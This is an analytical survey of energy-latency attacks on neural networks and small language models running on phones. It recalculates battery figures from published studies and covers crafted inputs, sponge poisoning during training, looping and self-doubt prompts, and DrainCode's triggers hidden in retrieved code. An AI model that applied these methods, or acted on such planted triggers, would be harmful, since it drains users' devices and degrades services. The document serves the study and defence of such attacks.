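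The missing output lengths matter most for interpreting the factor of 30. If the crafted translation had 200 tokens, the phone used about 0.24 joules per token, compared with less than 0.06 for the ordinary translation, which had 29 tokens. A difference that large between tokens from the same model would suggest recomputation or an error in the ordinary measurement. If the crafted translation instead had 870 tokens, the energy per token would be about the same in both runs, and length alone would explain the factor of 30.

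Chen and colleagues' test would be easy to repeat, since T5 is public and both papers print the two sentences. Someone with an S9+ could run each sentence with and without a store and count the output tokens. They would have to translate the ordinary sentence several thousand times to avoid the rounding problem, because by the published figures 300 translations use less than one percent of the battery.

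## Can a model be made to use more energy without producing longer output?

Longer output, perhaps combined with recomputation, probably accounts for the Galaxy S9+ result. An attacker can also make each run of a model do more work without lengthening the output. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an attack can undo that saving. In simulations of such chips, crafted pictures raised an image classifier's energy use by about 3 percent, and tampering with a model's training raised it by up to 57 percent. The evidence from phones is weaker than the published battery figures suggest.

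### What a chip saves by skipping zeros

A neural network computes its intermediate values, called activations, layer by layer. Many image networks pass each result through a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. If four results are 0.7, −1.2, −0.3 and 0.4, the next layer receives 0.7, 0, 0 and 0.4. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are zero, here 50 percent. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so a chip can skip half of the multiplications that use these values. An input that raises the third result from −0.3 to 0.1 leaves three values to process instead of two.

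*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work that found that 44 percent of the operations in neural networks involve a zero. Ordinary graphics processors generally don't skip zeros scattered among the activations, according to Gu and colleagues. Some phone chips save energy by skipping zeros. Wang and colleagues cite Samsung's Exynos 9820, whose neural accelerator performs 3.6 trillion operations per joule on a network without zero weights and 11.5 trillion when 75 percent of the weights are zero. But weights are stored in the model and stay the same for every input, so a crafted input can't remove that saving.

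The attack can at most cancel what the chip was saving:

highest possible energy factor = energy without skipping / energy with skipping

If skipping computation saves 20 percent of a model's energy, an input that prevents skipping can increase energy use by a factor of at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The increase from delaying the end token is limited only by the cap on output length.

### Crafted pictures

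Shumailov and colleagues tested seven image classifiers on a simulated zero-skipping chip. They either evolved pictures over many generations or used the gradient to increase the activations. The table gives the better of the two methods' results for four of the models, with percentages calculated from their figures.

| Model | Share of full energy, ordinary picture | Share, crafted picture | Increase | Increase if skipping saved nothing |
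|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.1% | 89.9% | 3.1% | 15% |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.5% | 78.3% | 3.6% | 32% |
| DenseNet-161 | 71.1% | 72.6% | 2.2% | 41% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.1% | 84.4% | 2.9% | 22% |

On some of these models, no picture can reach the figure in the last column. Shumailov and colleagues calculated that at most 81 percent of DenseNet-161's values can be non-zero for any picture, compared with 75 percent for ordinary pictures. A network's structure therefore limits how much an attacker can change its sparsity.

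Later work found an effect of about the same size. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report that te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *The SkipSponge Attack*, found an increase in energy use of at most about 3 percent on the classifiers they tested. Gu and colleagues add that te Lintelo's team could not reproduce the original results, although Shumailov and colleagues had claimed an increase of only 1 to 3 percent for images.

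*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) explains why certain pictures produce fewer zeros. A model's first layers detect patterns such as edges. An evenly coloured picture has none, so the layers' outputs cluster tightly around zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs, more often upwards than downwards. Even a small upward shift makes almost all of them positive, so ReLU lets them through. In a picture full of contrast, the outputs are spread widely, so many stay negative and ReLU sets them to zero.

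An attacker hardly needs to search for inputs that raise a model's density, the share of its values that are non-zero after ReLU. In Müller and Quiring's tests on MobileNetV2, density was 62.1 percent for ordinary photographs, 67.2 percent for pictures that took 50 minutes each to evolve, and 68.4 percent for nearly uniform pictures that took almost no time to make. Choosing the photographs with the highest density from a public collection gave 66.9 percent. Müller and Quiring did not measure energy, but if energy use rises with density as it did for Shumailov and colleagues, processing the nearly uniform pictures would use roughly 4 percent more than processing ordinary photographs. A photograph of a clear sky could have some of this effect by accident.

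### Where the thirtyfold increases came from

Most of the thirtyfold increase that Shumailov and colleagues found on language models came from processing more tokens. On four translators, short crafted texts multiplied energy use on a graphics processor by 4.3, 26, 28 and 31. Random strings multiplied it by 1.4 to 2.8, because they split into more tokens. In the test on Microsoft's translation service, inputs of 50 characters produced translations thousands of characters long. The largest increases required access to the translator under attack. Texts crafted for one translator multiplied its energy use by 41, but multiplied that of three others by only 1.8 to 2.8.

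Some tests raised energy use without producing longer output. RoBERTa only assigns a label to a text, so the extra work came from processing the input. Crafted texts roughly doubled its energy use on two tasks at the longest input size. On a third task, identifying what a pronoun refers to, they increased it 27-fold. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the software may have run the model once for each possible answer, so texts with more candidates would have needed more runs.

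### Sponge poisoning

A crafted picture raises energy use only while the model classifies that picture. Sponge poisoning instead alters the model during training so that it uses more energy on ordinary inputs while staying accurate. Cinà and colleagues, who introduced it, assume that the attacker controls at least part of the training, for instance because a company has outsourced the work. The company then checks the finished model's accuracy, finds nothing wrong and releases it.

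Normal training adjusts the weights to make the model's errors small. The poisoned version minimises

errors on all training examples − *λ* × activity on the poisoned examples

where *λ* sets how much the attacker values energy use over accuracy. The activity term estimates how many activations are not zero:

activity = Σ *a*² / (*a*² + *σ*), summed over every activation *a* in every layer

An activation of zero adds nothing to the sum, while one much larger than the square root of *σ* adds almost 1. With *σ* at one millionth, the value in Wang and colleagues' phone tests, an activation of 0.01 adds 0.99. An exact count would jump from 0 to 1, which would give the training procedure no direction to follow. The formula replaces that jump with a steep slope, but if *σ* is too small, the slope becomes too steep to be useful.

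Shumailov and colleagues maximised the size of the activations. Cinà and colleagues argue that this works poorly for poisoning, because a few large activations can raise the total without reducing the number of zeros. Maximising activation size also conflicts with weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small. Cinà and colleagues' formula instead lets the model produce many small non-zero values. They also repaired poisoned models by reversing the sign of the formula's activity term, which trains a model to use less energy.

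According to Gu and colleagues' summary of the results, poisoning 5 to 15 percent of the training updates multiplied energy use on a simulated chip by up to 1.57 and changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points. An increase that large is possible only if skipping had been cutting energy use by at least 36 percent.

Te Lintelo and colleagues' SkipSponge attack changes a finished model instead. It raises the biases, which are constants the network adds to its sums before ReLU, so that more results are above zero. Gu and colleagues report energy increases of 1.4 to 13.1 percent, using less than 1 percent of the training data. They also describe a poisoned model that uses extra energy only when a picture contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, which would make the tampering harder to find in an ordinary battery test.

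### Two phone studies from 2023

Wang and colleagues poisoned MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, two image classifiers designed for phones. They ran clean and poisoned versions on one phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor and another with the older Snapdragon 845. The models sorted photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten categories. The phones were in flight mode with the screen at its dimmest, and each test began with a full battery. The team concluded that poisoning clearly raised energy use on the newer phone but had no clear effect on the older one.

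Paul and Kourtellis tested MobileNetV2 and a larger classifier, ResNet-18, on a Samsung Galaxy S20 and a Nexus 5, using the same photographs. In their scenario, a malicious app with full control of the phone replaces another app's model with a poisoned one. On average, the poisoned models took 13 percent longer and drained the battery 15 percent faster. The difference was small for MobileNetV2 on the Galaxy S20 but marked on the Nexus 5, so they concluded that the attack works better on low-end phones.

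### Recalculating the energy

On the newer phone, the displayed battery level fell by 16 percentage points with the clean MobileNetV3 and by 21 with the most strongly poisoned version. That suggests 31 percent more energy. But Wang and colleagues also recorded current and voltage through Android's BatteryManager, and their tables give average power and total time for the same runs, with the first ten rounds listed separately. The power columns are labelled in milliwatts but must be in microwatts, since the phone would otherwise have drawn more than 6 kilowatts. For the rounds after the first ten, multiplying power by time gives:

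clean: 6.32 W × 2,229 s = 14.1 kJ

poisoned: 7.08 W × 2,033 s = 14.4 kJ

The increase is 2 percent instead of 31. The next table repeats the calculation for both phones and both models, using the most strongly poisoned MobileNetV3. The older phone evidently ran fewer rounds, so its totals can't be compared with the newer phone's.

| Phone and model | Fall in displayed level, clean → poisoned | Calculated energy, clean → poisoned | Change in energy |
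|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 16 → 21 points | 14.1 → 14.4 kJ | +2.1% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 16 → 20 points | 11.3 → 11.2 kJ | −1.0% |
| 845, MobileNetV3 | 16 → 18 points | 4.90 → 4.88 kJ | −0.4% |
| 845, MobileNetV2 | 14 → 16 points | 3.92 → 3.96 kJ | +0.9% |

Adding the first ten rounds changes little. The increase for MobileNetV3 on the newer phone becomes 2.3 percent. A more mildly poisoned version of the same model used about 4 percent less energy than the clean one, although the display fell by 20 points. Wang and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

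The gap between 16 and 21 percentage points is too large to come from rounding, but the battery display may have been wrong. Over all the rounds, current multiplied by time comes to 1,043 mAh for the clean MobileNetV3 and 1,081 mAh for the poisoned one, or 22.7 and 23.5 percent of the phone's 4,600 mAh battery. The 21 points displayed for the poisoned model are fairly close to its figure, but the 16 displayed for the clean model are much too low. The display may therefore have exaggerated the difference by understating the clean model's consumption, for example by staying at 100 percent for some time at the start. A constant percentage error in the current readings would not change the ratio of the two charges.

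The poisoned MobileNetV3 also drew 12 percent more power in the later rounds but finished 9 percent sooner. This looks more like a processor running faster than one doing more work. Battery Historian's chart shows a higher hourly discharge rate for such a run, even if the whole job uses hardly any more energy.

Poisoning might still work on a phone whose chip and software skip zeros. Wang and colleagues say they tested the main processor "with its built-in accelerators", but they don't show that it skipped any zeros while running these models. In their simulator, the poisoned MobileNetV2 used about 94 percent of the energy it would need without skipping. If the clean version used 82 percent, like the one Shumailov and colleagues simulated, poisoning should have increased energy use by about 14 percent, but the phone's readings show no such increase.

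### Do newer or older phones suffer more?

Wang and colleagues' answer is more plausible in theory. A newer phone is more likely to have an accelerator that saves energy by skipping zeros, and an input can't take away that saving on a chip that never skipped them. But the energy readings don't support their finding that the newer phone was affected, so the theory hasn't been confirmed on a phone.

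Zero-skipping hardware doesn't easily explain Paul and Kourtellis's result for the Nexus 5, a phone from 2013. Müller and Quiring point out that software can skip zeros on an ordinary processor, but Paul and Kourtellis don't say whether the phones' software did. Their battery figure also adds little to their timing figure, because it comes from Battery Historian, whose estimates depend largely on running time. A model that runs 13 percent longer will therefore appear to use about 13 percent more energy.

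The test may also have been too short for the attack to show in the battery level. Each run used at least 2,000 photographs. In Wang and colleagues' study, a clean MobileNetV3 used about 16 millijoules per photograph, assuming 100 rounds of 10,000 photographs, as the method section implies. At that rate, 2,000 photographs would use 32 joules, less than 0.1 percent of the energy in a 3,500 mAh battery. The Nexus 5 probably needed more energy per photograph, but a 15 percent difference would still be far too small to see in the battery level.

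In *SoK*, a review of attacks on AI models in phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still list Wang and colleagues' study as their only example of an energy-latency attack and call the area largely underexplored. They accept the reported increase in energy use but warn that the attack may have no effect on chips whose energy use doesn't depend on zeros. The review's first author also worked on Wang and colleagues' study.

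### Networks that compute only when something changes

Spiking neural networks depend even more on inactivity to save energy. Their neurons send a brief pulse, or spike, only when incoming signals push them over a threshold. On a chip built for such networks, energy use is roughly proportional to the number of connections that spikes travel along, so an attacker tries to trigger as many spikes as possible.

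*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* attacked three spiking networks that recognised handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. Inputs crafted one at a time multiplied the networks' work by 1.5, 1.6 and 2.6, and the networks still gave the same answer at least 98 percent of the time. Crafting a single gesture took about four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, which is far too slow for a live sensor. The paper therefore also tested one fixed pattern applied to every input, which multiplied the work by only 1.09 to 1.24 and changed 9 to 27 percent of the answers.

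The energy figures are estimates for Loihi, a research chip from Intel, and leave out the power the chip uses regardless of spikes. For a device that recognises one gesture per second all day, the fixed pattern would add about 70 joules, or 0.14 percent of a 3,500 mAh phone battery.

### Networks that can stop early

Larger increases are possible when a network normally skips much of its computation. An early-exit network answers partway through if it is confident enough. A crafted input keeps its confidence low, so the network runs all its layers. Gu and colleagues describe one attack that eliminated up to 100 percent of the computational savings in such networks, and another that raised energy use by up to 2,000 percent, to 21 times the normal level. Object detectors have a different weakness. They first propose many boxes around possible objects and then remove duplicates, so a picture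 that triggers thousands of false boxes slows the second stage. One such attack made a detector take up to ten times as long per picture.

### How the sizes compare

| Method | Tested on | Energy factor |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted pictures | simulated chip | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Sponge poisoning | simulated chip | up to 1.57 |
| Sponge poisoning, Wang and colleagues (recalculated) | two phones | 0.99 to 1.02 |
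| Sponge poisoning, Paul and Kourtellis | two phones | 1.15 on average |
| Crafted inputs for spiking networks | estimate for Loihi | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| One inserted character, T5 translator | server CPU | 2.9 on average |
| One replaced token, Helsinki translator | server CPU | 31.5 on average |

Gu and colleagues mention one larger figure, an overhead of about fourfold for battery drain in small connected sensors. Otherwise, removing zeros has much less effect than delaying the end token. It probably matters least for newer language models, many of which replace ReLU with smoother functions that rarely produce an exact zero.

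The difference is even larger in joules. The poisoned MobileNetV3 used at most about 0.4 millijoules more per photograph than the clean one, while one translation of the crafted sentence on the Galaxy S9+ used about 48 joules. But a poisoned model uses extra energy every time it runs. If an app's model normally uses 10 percent of the battery each day, a version that needs 15 percent more energy would use another 1.5 percent of the battery, as much as translating the crafted sentence 15 times.

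## How much could a crafted input cost on a current phone?

Chat models that run on phones write much longer texts than translation models do, so one crafted prompt could use far more energy than the crafted sentence did on the Galaxy S9+. If a small chat model on a Pixel 8 Pro kept writing until it filled 4,096 tokens, the limit of Apple's on-device model, it would run for five to nine minutes and use roughly 3 to 4 percent of a 5,000 mAh battery. This estimate combines Apple's limit with energy readings from ordinary prompts on a Pixel, because the recent attacks that make language models write too much ran on servers.

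### How long can an answer get?

Apple lets app developers use the language model built into its phones for tasks such as summarising an article. According to Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note for those developers, the model has a context window of 4,096 tokens per session. The context window is the number of tokens the model can process at once, including the app's instructions, earlier exchanges in the session, the current prompt and the answer. In English, a token is three to four characters, so a session holds about 12,000 to 16,000 characters. In Chinese, Japanese or Korean, a token is roughly one character. An Apple engineer gives the same token limit in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple forum thread that followed the company's 2026 developer conference.

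The shared window acts as an output cap:

longest possible answer = 4,096 − tokens already in the session

A short question leaves almost the whole window for the answer, while a long chat leaves little. Developers can cap the answer at a shorter length, but Apple recommends this only as protection against unexpectedly long output, because cutting off an answer can leave a broken sentence.

### Energy per token on a Pixel

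*How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* separately reports the energy five small chat models use to read prompts and to write replies. The table shows its averages for plainly worded, open-ended prompts on a Pixel 8 Pro. The last two columns are energy divided by the number of tokens.

| Model | Prompt → answer (tokens) | Reading | Writing | Per token read | Per token written |
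|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 62 → 243 | 30 J | 67 J | 0.48 J | 0.28 J |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50 → 234 | 49 J | 80 J | 0.98 J | 0.34 J |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 56 → 380 | 125 J | 156 J | 2.2 J | 0.41 J |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50 → 272 | 154 J | 156 J | 3.1 J | 0.57 J |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41 → 538 | 24 J | 381 J | 0.58 J | 0.71 J |

One answer therefore used between 97 and 405 joules. A 5,000 mAh battery at 3.85 volts holds about 69,300 joules, so each answer used 0.1 to 0.6 percent of a full charge. The readings cover the whole phone, including the dimmed screen. Huang and colleagues ran twenty conversations with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a Xiaomi 15 Pro, which used about 300 joules each on average. That is close to the Pixel's 310 joules for the same model, though the two tests used different texts.

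A faster phone doesn't necessarily use less energy. Llama took 24 seconds to write its answer on the Pixel 8 Pro and 36 seconds on the older Pixel 7, but the Pixel 7 drew 3.4 watts, compared with 6.4 for the Pixel 8 Pro. Writing the answer therefore used about 122 joules on the Pixel 7 and 156 on the Pixel 8 Pro.

Two Pixel phones were surprisingly slow to read prompts. On the Pixel 8 Pro, Llama took 35 seconds to read 56 tokens, longer than it took to write 380. Tao and colleagues found that reading a prompt took an average of 87 seconds on a Pixel 9a, but 0.115 seconds on an Orange Pi 5 Pro, a small single-board computer. Both devices wrote a token in about a tenth of a second, so the cause is probably inefficient phone software rather than the models. Huang and colleagues' phones, which ran different software, did not have this problem.

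### How much does ordinary wording change the energy?

The variation among ordinary prompts gives a baseline for judging an attack's effect. The study that produced the Pixel figures compared 404 prompts in 7,620 runs. Some prompts differed only in style: aggressive, conversational, polite or technical wording, a different layout, a role for the model to play, or a request to reason step by step. These changes hardly affected the energy per token but did affect the length of the answer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, giving the model a role raised the energy used to write the answer from 156 to 173 joules, and a different layout lowered it to 112.

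In the paper's averages, requests for step-by-step reasoning shortened answers on three of the five models, including a drop from 272 to 204 tokens on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper nevertheless states that these requests consistently increase the number of tokens. That statement may be based on ratios calculated separately for each question, which can differ from the ratio of the averages.

Irrelevant information had a much larger effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote arithmetic problems, yes/no questions and science questions to include distracting names and numbers without changing the right answer. The rewritten prompts were two to three times as long. The total energy for reading the prompts and writing the answers was 1.6 to 2.6 times that of the originals, across all five models and all three sets of questions. The largest increase was for Qwen2.5-0.5B on the arithmetic problems, from 93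 to 238 joules. Llama's accuracy on the same problems fell from 76 to 24 percent.

Tao and colleagues replaced the instruction verb with each of ten alternatives in 50 writing tasks and in 50 requests to classify a restaurant or shop review as positive or negative. In the writing tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B used 18.5 percent less energy than its average when told to "create", and Qwen2.5-1.5B used 26.5 percent more than its average when told to "craft". In the review tasks, "label" led to 49 percent less energy use than average across the five models and "analyze" to 36 percent more, so "analyze" required about 2.6 times as much energy as "label". A request to label a review tends to get a one-word answer, whereas a request to analyze it invites an explanation.

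These figures come from the Orange Pi, although the abstract describes them as smartphone measurements. For the reviews, the verbs ranked in almost the same order on the Pixel 9a as on the Orange Pi, with a correlation of 0.94 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the correlation was only 0.26 for the writing tasks. Tao and colleagues ran each test once, so part of the effect in the writing tasks may be due to chance.

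They also capped answers at 1,000 tokens because small models occasionally fell into endless loops. Their Gemma model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, often repeated itself until it reached the cap. At a tenth of a second per token, an answer that long would occupy the phone for 100 seconds, even without an attacker.

### Making a model repeat itself

*LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that causes such loops on purpose. Earlier attacks mainly delay the end token, which is harder to control through the prompt as the answer grows. A loop sustains itself because once a model has written the same symbols several times, writing them again becomes the most probable continuation.

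Repetition in the prompt alone rarely starts a loop in a chat model, because the model tends to ignore it. It has to start repeating the symbols in its own answer. LoopLLM therefore adds 30 tokens to an ordinary question, made up of one repeated symbol or a repeated group of five, and then replaces individual tokens to make this score small:

loss = −(1/*N*) × Σᵢ log Σⱼ *pᵢ*(*tⱼ*)

*N* is the number of output steps, and *pᵢ*(*tⱼ*) is the probability at step *i* of the *j*th token in the repeated group. The score falls when any of these tokens becomes more likely at any step. As in NMTSloth, the method uses the gradient to choose which replacements to try.

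The researchers tested two of the models in the Pixel table, with answers capped at 1,024 tokens. The table gives the average answer length.

| Prompt | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 294 | 270 |
| Question plus a request to answer endlessly | 507 | 412 |
| LLMEffiChecker, word edits | 680 | 711 |
| LoopLLM, one repeated symbol | 1,024 | 836 |

The models kept looping under higher caps. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, the average answer grew from 353 to 3,892 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B and from 188 to 3,730 on GLM-4-9B. Both models are several times larger than those in the phone tests, so this is only indirect evidence for a small model on a phone.

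Li and colleagues ran each crafted prompt 16 times and counted it as a success if at least 3 runs reached the cap. The 65 percent success rate on Gemma is therefore the share of prompts that met this threshold, not the chance that a single run will reach the cap. Most tests required access to the model's internals, but prompts crafted on two Llama models were also tested on two commercial models that the search had not used. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, the outputs averaged 927 tokens on DeepSeek-V3 and 894 on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

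### Making a model doubt itself

An attacker can also lengthen a reasoning model's output by targeting its intermediate steps. In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for a 20-token prefix that makes the model begin with a doubtful phrase, such as a remark that it needs "to add a twist". The search also rewarded prefixes that keep the model's attention on that phrase whenever it writes words like "wait", and that make its next token less certain. The model then keeps questioning its reasoning.

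In tests by Miao and colleagues, an attack made a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 write an average of 13,346 tokens on school arithmetic problems instead of 424, or 31.5 times as many. The time rose from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds, a factor of 22. The same attack lengthened answers only 3.3-fold on the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. These tests ran on server hardware. On Apple's phone model, the context window would cut off such an answer before it reached a third of that length.

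### When energy rises less than length

*DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on programming assistants that look up existing code before they write more. The attacker hides a short trigger in the code library. When the assistant retrieves that code, the trigger makes the model add unnecessary functions after the code the user wanted.

The abstract's two figures, output more than three times as long and 49 percent more energy, come from different models. The next table gives both figures for each model, averaged per request on server graphics cards with a cap of 1,024 tokens. RepoEval consists of functions from real software projects, and Odex consists of short programming problems.

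| Model | RepoEval: length | RepoEval: energy | Odex: length | Odex: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-7B | × 3.3 | × 2.5 | × 10.7 | × 11.0 |
| CodeQwen-7B | × 2.2 | × 1.5 | × 23.3 | × 16.0 |
| InternLM2-7B | × 2.4 | × 1.6 | × 11.7 | × 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B | × 2.2 | × 2.0 | × 17.8 | × 13.1 |

Energy rose by a smaller factor than length in seven of the eight comparisons. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports a similar gap for InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Pictures crafted with an older method increased the length of its answers by a factor of 3.9, from 86 to 332 tokens, and its energy use by a factor of 2.9, from 429 to 1,242 joules.

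The fixed energy needed to read the prompt explains part of the gap, but not all of DrainCode's results. If it explained everything, reading the prompt would have to take CodeQwen about 3,200 joules per request on RepoEval and only 150 on Odex, although the assistant could retrieve up to 2,048 tokens of code in both. Average power also fell in the longer RepoEval runs, from 248 to 200 watts on CodeQwen, and the energy figures alone aren't enough to explain why.

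A phone estimate should therefore count the energy used to read the input separately, because multiplying an ordinary request's total energy by the increase in length can give a result that is far too high. Li and colleagues' server measurements support this method, since energy rose almost linearly with output length up to 1,024 tokens. The unexplained part of DrainCode's gap doesn't justify lowering a phone estimate further, because longer answers used more energy per token on the Pixel.

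### From tokens to battery

The first estimate combines LoopLLM's answer lengths with energy measurements from the Pixel 8 Pro. It assumes the ordinary prompt is as long as the one in the Pixel test and the crafted prompt is 30 tokens longer. The Pixel study also measured prompts about as long as the crafted one, so the estimate doesn't need to extrapolate the energy used to read it.

Llama, ordinary: 125 J + 294 × 0.41 J = 246 J

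Llama, crafted: 183 J + 1,024 × 0.41 J = 603 J

The crafted prompt makes the answer 3.5 times as long but multiplies energy use by only 2.5. For Gemma, the same calculation gives an increase from 215 to 620 joules, a factor of 2.9. On either model, one crafted prompt would use about 0.9 percent of a 5,000 mAh battery. These factors are close to those in the Pixel study, where irrelevant details multiplied energy use by up to 2.6.

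A higher cap makes the attack use much more energy. If reading used no energy and every output token used the same amount, the energy factor would equal the step factor, which is the cap divided by the normal answer length. The next table includes the reading energy and uses Apple's limit of 4,096 tokens for the prompt and answer together. The crafted prompt leaves 4,010 to 4,025 of those tokens for the answer.

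| Model | Ordinary answer | Answer at the cap | Length factor | Energy factor | Time at the cap | Share of 5,000 mAh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 281 J | 1,830 J | 10.6 | 6.5 | 5.1 min | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 310 J | 2,530 J | 14.8 | 8.2 | 8.6 min | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 405 J | 2,880 J | 7.5 | 7.1 | 8.0 min | 4.2% |

Each such answer would use 3.8 to 5.9 percent of a 3,500 mAh battery. About 24 to 38 of them would empty the larger battery, while it would take about a thousand translations of the crafted sentence to empty the Galaxy S9+. Multiplying Llama's ordinary 281 joules by the length factor would have given almost 3,000 joules, 62 percent more than the result when reading is calculated separately.

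The amplification factor depends heavily on the task. If Llama normally wrote a 40-token translation instead of a 380-token answer, the length factor would rise to 100. The energy factor would be about 13, because reading the prompt takes most of the energy in such a short request. An answer at the cap would drain the same 1,830 joules in both cases.

Apple's own model isn't in the table, so an iPhone could use more or less. The largest uncertainty in the calculation itself is how much energy tokens late in a long answer use. Gemma used 0.61 joules per output token in answers that averaged 174 tokens and 0.71 in answers that averaged 538. If energy per token kept rising linearly with answer length, the average over 4,025 tokens would be about 1.7 joules, and one answer would use almost 10 percent of the battery. This estimate goes far beyond the measured lengths, and the rise may not be linear,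 since answers of 88 tokens used no less energy per token than those of 174. Still, the measured increase suggests that the table's figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

The software on the Pixel read prompts so inefficiently that an attacker wouldn't need a crafted one. Llama used about 2 joules to read each additional prompt token, five times as much as to generate one. At that rate, reading an ordinary 4,000-token document would use about 8,100 joules, or 12 percent of a 5,000 mAh battery, and take 35 minutes. Most people would close the app long before then. With software that reads prompts efficiently, generating the long answer would again use more energy than reading the prompt.

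### Would heat change the estimate?

Both wording studies fixed the processor's speed, so neither shows what happens when a phone overheats. An answer that takes eight minutes to generate is long enough to warm a phone considerably.

If Gemma slowed down throughout its answer as the image model did in the sponge-poisoning test on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 phone, the answer would take ten minutes instead of eight and use 3.6 percent of the battery instead of 4.2. But Gemma drew only about 6 watts on the Pixel, roughly what the Snapdragon phone drew after slowing down. The fixed speeds may already be close to a throttled phone's, in which case throttling would change little.

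### What about transcription?

Battery use is harder to estimate for speech recognition. Li, Shangguan and colleagues (2025) studied recognisers that transcribe speech as it arrives in *Breaking Down Power Barriers in On-Device Streaming ASR*. They found that a parameter's effect on power depends on how often its part of the model runs and where in the phone's memory it is stored. By adjusting each part accordingly, they cut energy use by up to 47 percent with similar accuracy. Two recognisers that produce equally long transcripts can therefore use very different amounts of energy.

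If a phone ran Whisper as fast as the Apple computers that Durmus and colleagues timed and drew 9 watts, a 23-token transcript would use roughly 6 joules and a 448-token one roughly 24. Even the theoretical worst case, in which all six attempts reach the limit, would use about 120 joules, less than 0.2 percent of a 5,000 mAh battery. A slower phone would take longer and might use more energy. Still, a chat model with Apple's limit can write about 4,000 tokens, so a crafted recording is likely to drain the battery much less than a crafted chat prompt.

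## How could such an input reach someone's phone?

Chen and colleagues put the crafted sentence on the Galaxy S9+ themselves. To drain a stranger's phone, an attacker would have to know how the phone's model responds, get text or sound into the right app, and make the model process it often enough to matter. Learning about the model is fairly easy, because everyone who installs an offline translation app gets a copy of it. Getting the input into the app and having it processed repeatedly are much harder, and most people are probably more likely to encounter a runaway output by accident than through an attack.

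### Learning about the model

An attacker can install the same app on their own phone and try inputs there. The black-box version of NMTSloth needs only the length of each output. For the 29-word sentence in the S9+ test, it would need 29 translations to choose a word and, if that word had eight letters, 324 more to try every possible insertion of a letter or digit. Assuming the phone drew 5 watts, these 353 translations would take about two minutes if nearly all the outputs had normal length, and about an hour if they were all as long as the crafted one. These are estimates, since the published black-box tests ran on a server.

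The white-box version needs the model file, which is often easy to get. For *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) collected 62,822 Android apps from image-related categories. They unpacked them, searched for files in Google's TensorFlow Lite format and extracted 267 working models from 101 apps.

Many of these models closely resembled public ones. Of the 267, 182 were identical copies from a single Google software package. Of the other 85 models, 52 were more than 80 percent similar in structure to a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection. The three researchers then altered pictures to fool the models in ten apps. The attack was more than three times as successful when they knew which public model a developer had started from. Even so, only 23 percent of the altered pictures produced a wrong answer, and the researchers were not trying to increase energy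 use.

There is less evidence for translation and speech models. Of the extracted models, 255 were convolutional networks, the usual type for images, and the few text models mostly differed from one another. But an attacker doesn't need to extract T5, a Helsinki model or Whisper from an app that uses it unchanged, because anyone can download these models.

The 2026 review of attacks on phone models by Huang and colleagues describes tools that overcome some of the remaining obstacles. An app has to decrypt an encrypted model before running it, and ModelXtractor then copies the model from memory. Models prepared for phones normally can't compute gradients, which white-box attacks need, but REOM converts them back into a form that can. In place of iPhone apps, one team used the Android versions. Smart App Attack, a method that exploits the similarity to public models, succeeded on 38 of 53 Android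 apps. According to the review, extraction is still far from trivial because some developers use their own encryption and their own software for running models.

### Does an input crafted for one model work on another?

An attacker who can't get the target model could craft the input on a similar one, but the results for energy and output length are mixed. Shumailov and colleagues' texts lost most of their effect on other translators, and Cheng and colleagues' recordings seldom worked on a second voice model. LoopLLM's prompts transferred better, from Llama models to two commercial ones. Haque and colleagues list added delay on other models as one of SlothSpeech's measures, but give no results for it.

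These results come from models that different developers trained separately. A phone app is more likely to contain a public model that the app's developer has compressed or trained further, and the threefold advantage in the picture attacks suggests that inputs transfer better between such closely related models. For the same reason, an app update with a retrained model could stop an attack from working, and the attacker may have to search for a new input.

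### Four ways in

In their review, Huang and colleagues call it "a strong and less practical assumption" that an attacker can control what someone else's phone processes, because users normally decide what they photograph, say or type. They consider attacks through the model file more practical, since attackers can extract or modify the copy on their own phone. But to drain another person's battery this way, the attacker has to get the altered model onto that person's phone.

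A user could copy crafted text from a message or website and paste it into a translation app. The S9+ test shows that a phone uses extra energy once someone enters such a sentence, but not that an attacker can get a stranger to enter it. Copying preserves the exact characters, so the crafted input would arrive intact. One inserted bracket or letter is easy to overlook, whereas LoopLLM's 30 added tokens are conspicuous. However, the user would usually translate the text only once and would see the output running on.

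A crafted input could arrive in a message or web page that an app translates automatically. The attacker needs the user only to have automatic translation turned on. Gu and colleagues include messages and retrieved documents among the ways to deliver a latency attack. The closest demonstration is DrainCode, which hid a trigger in a code library and worked on programming assistants running on servers. It is reasonable to infer from how the models work that automatic translation on a phone carries the same danger, but none of the tests described so far delivered a crafted input this way.

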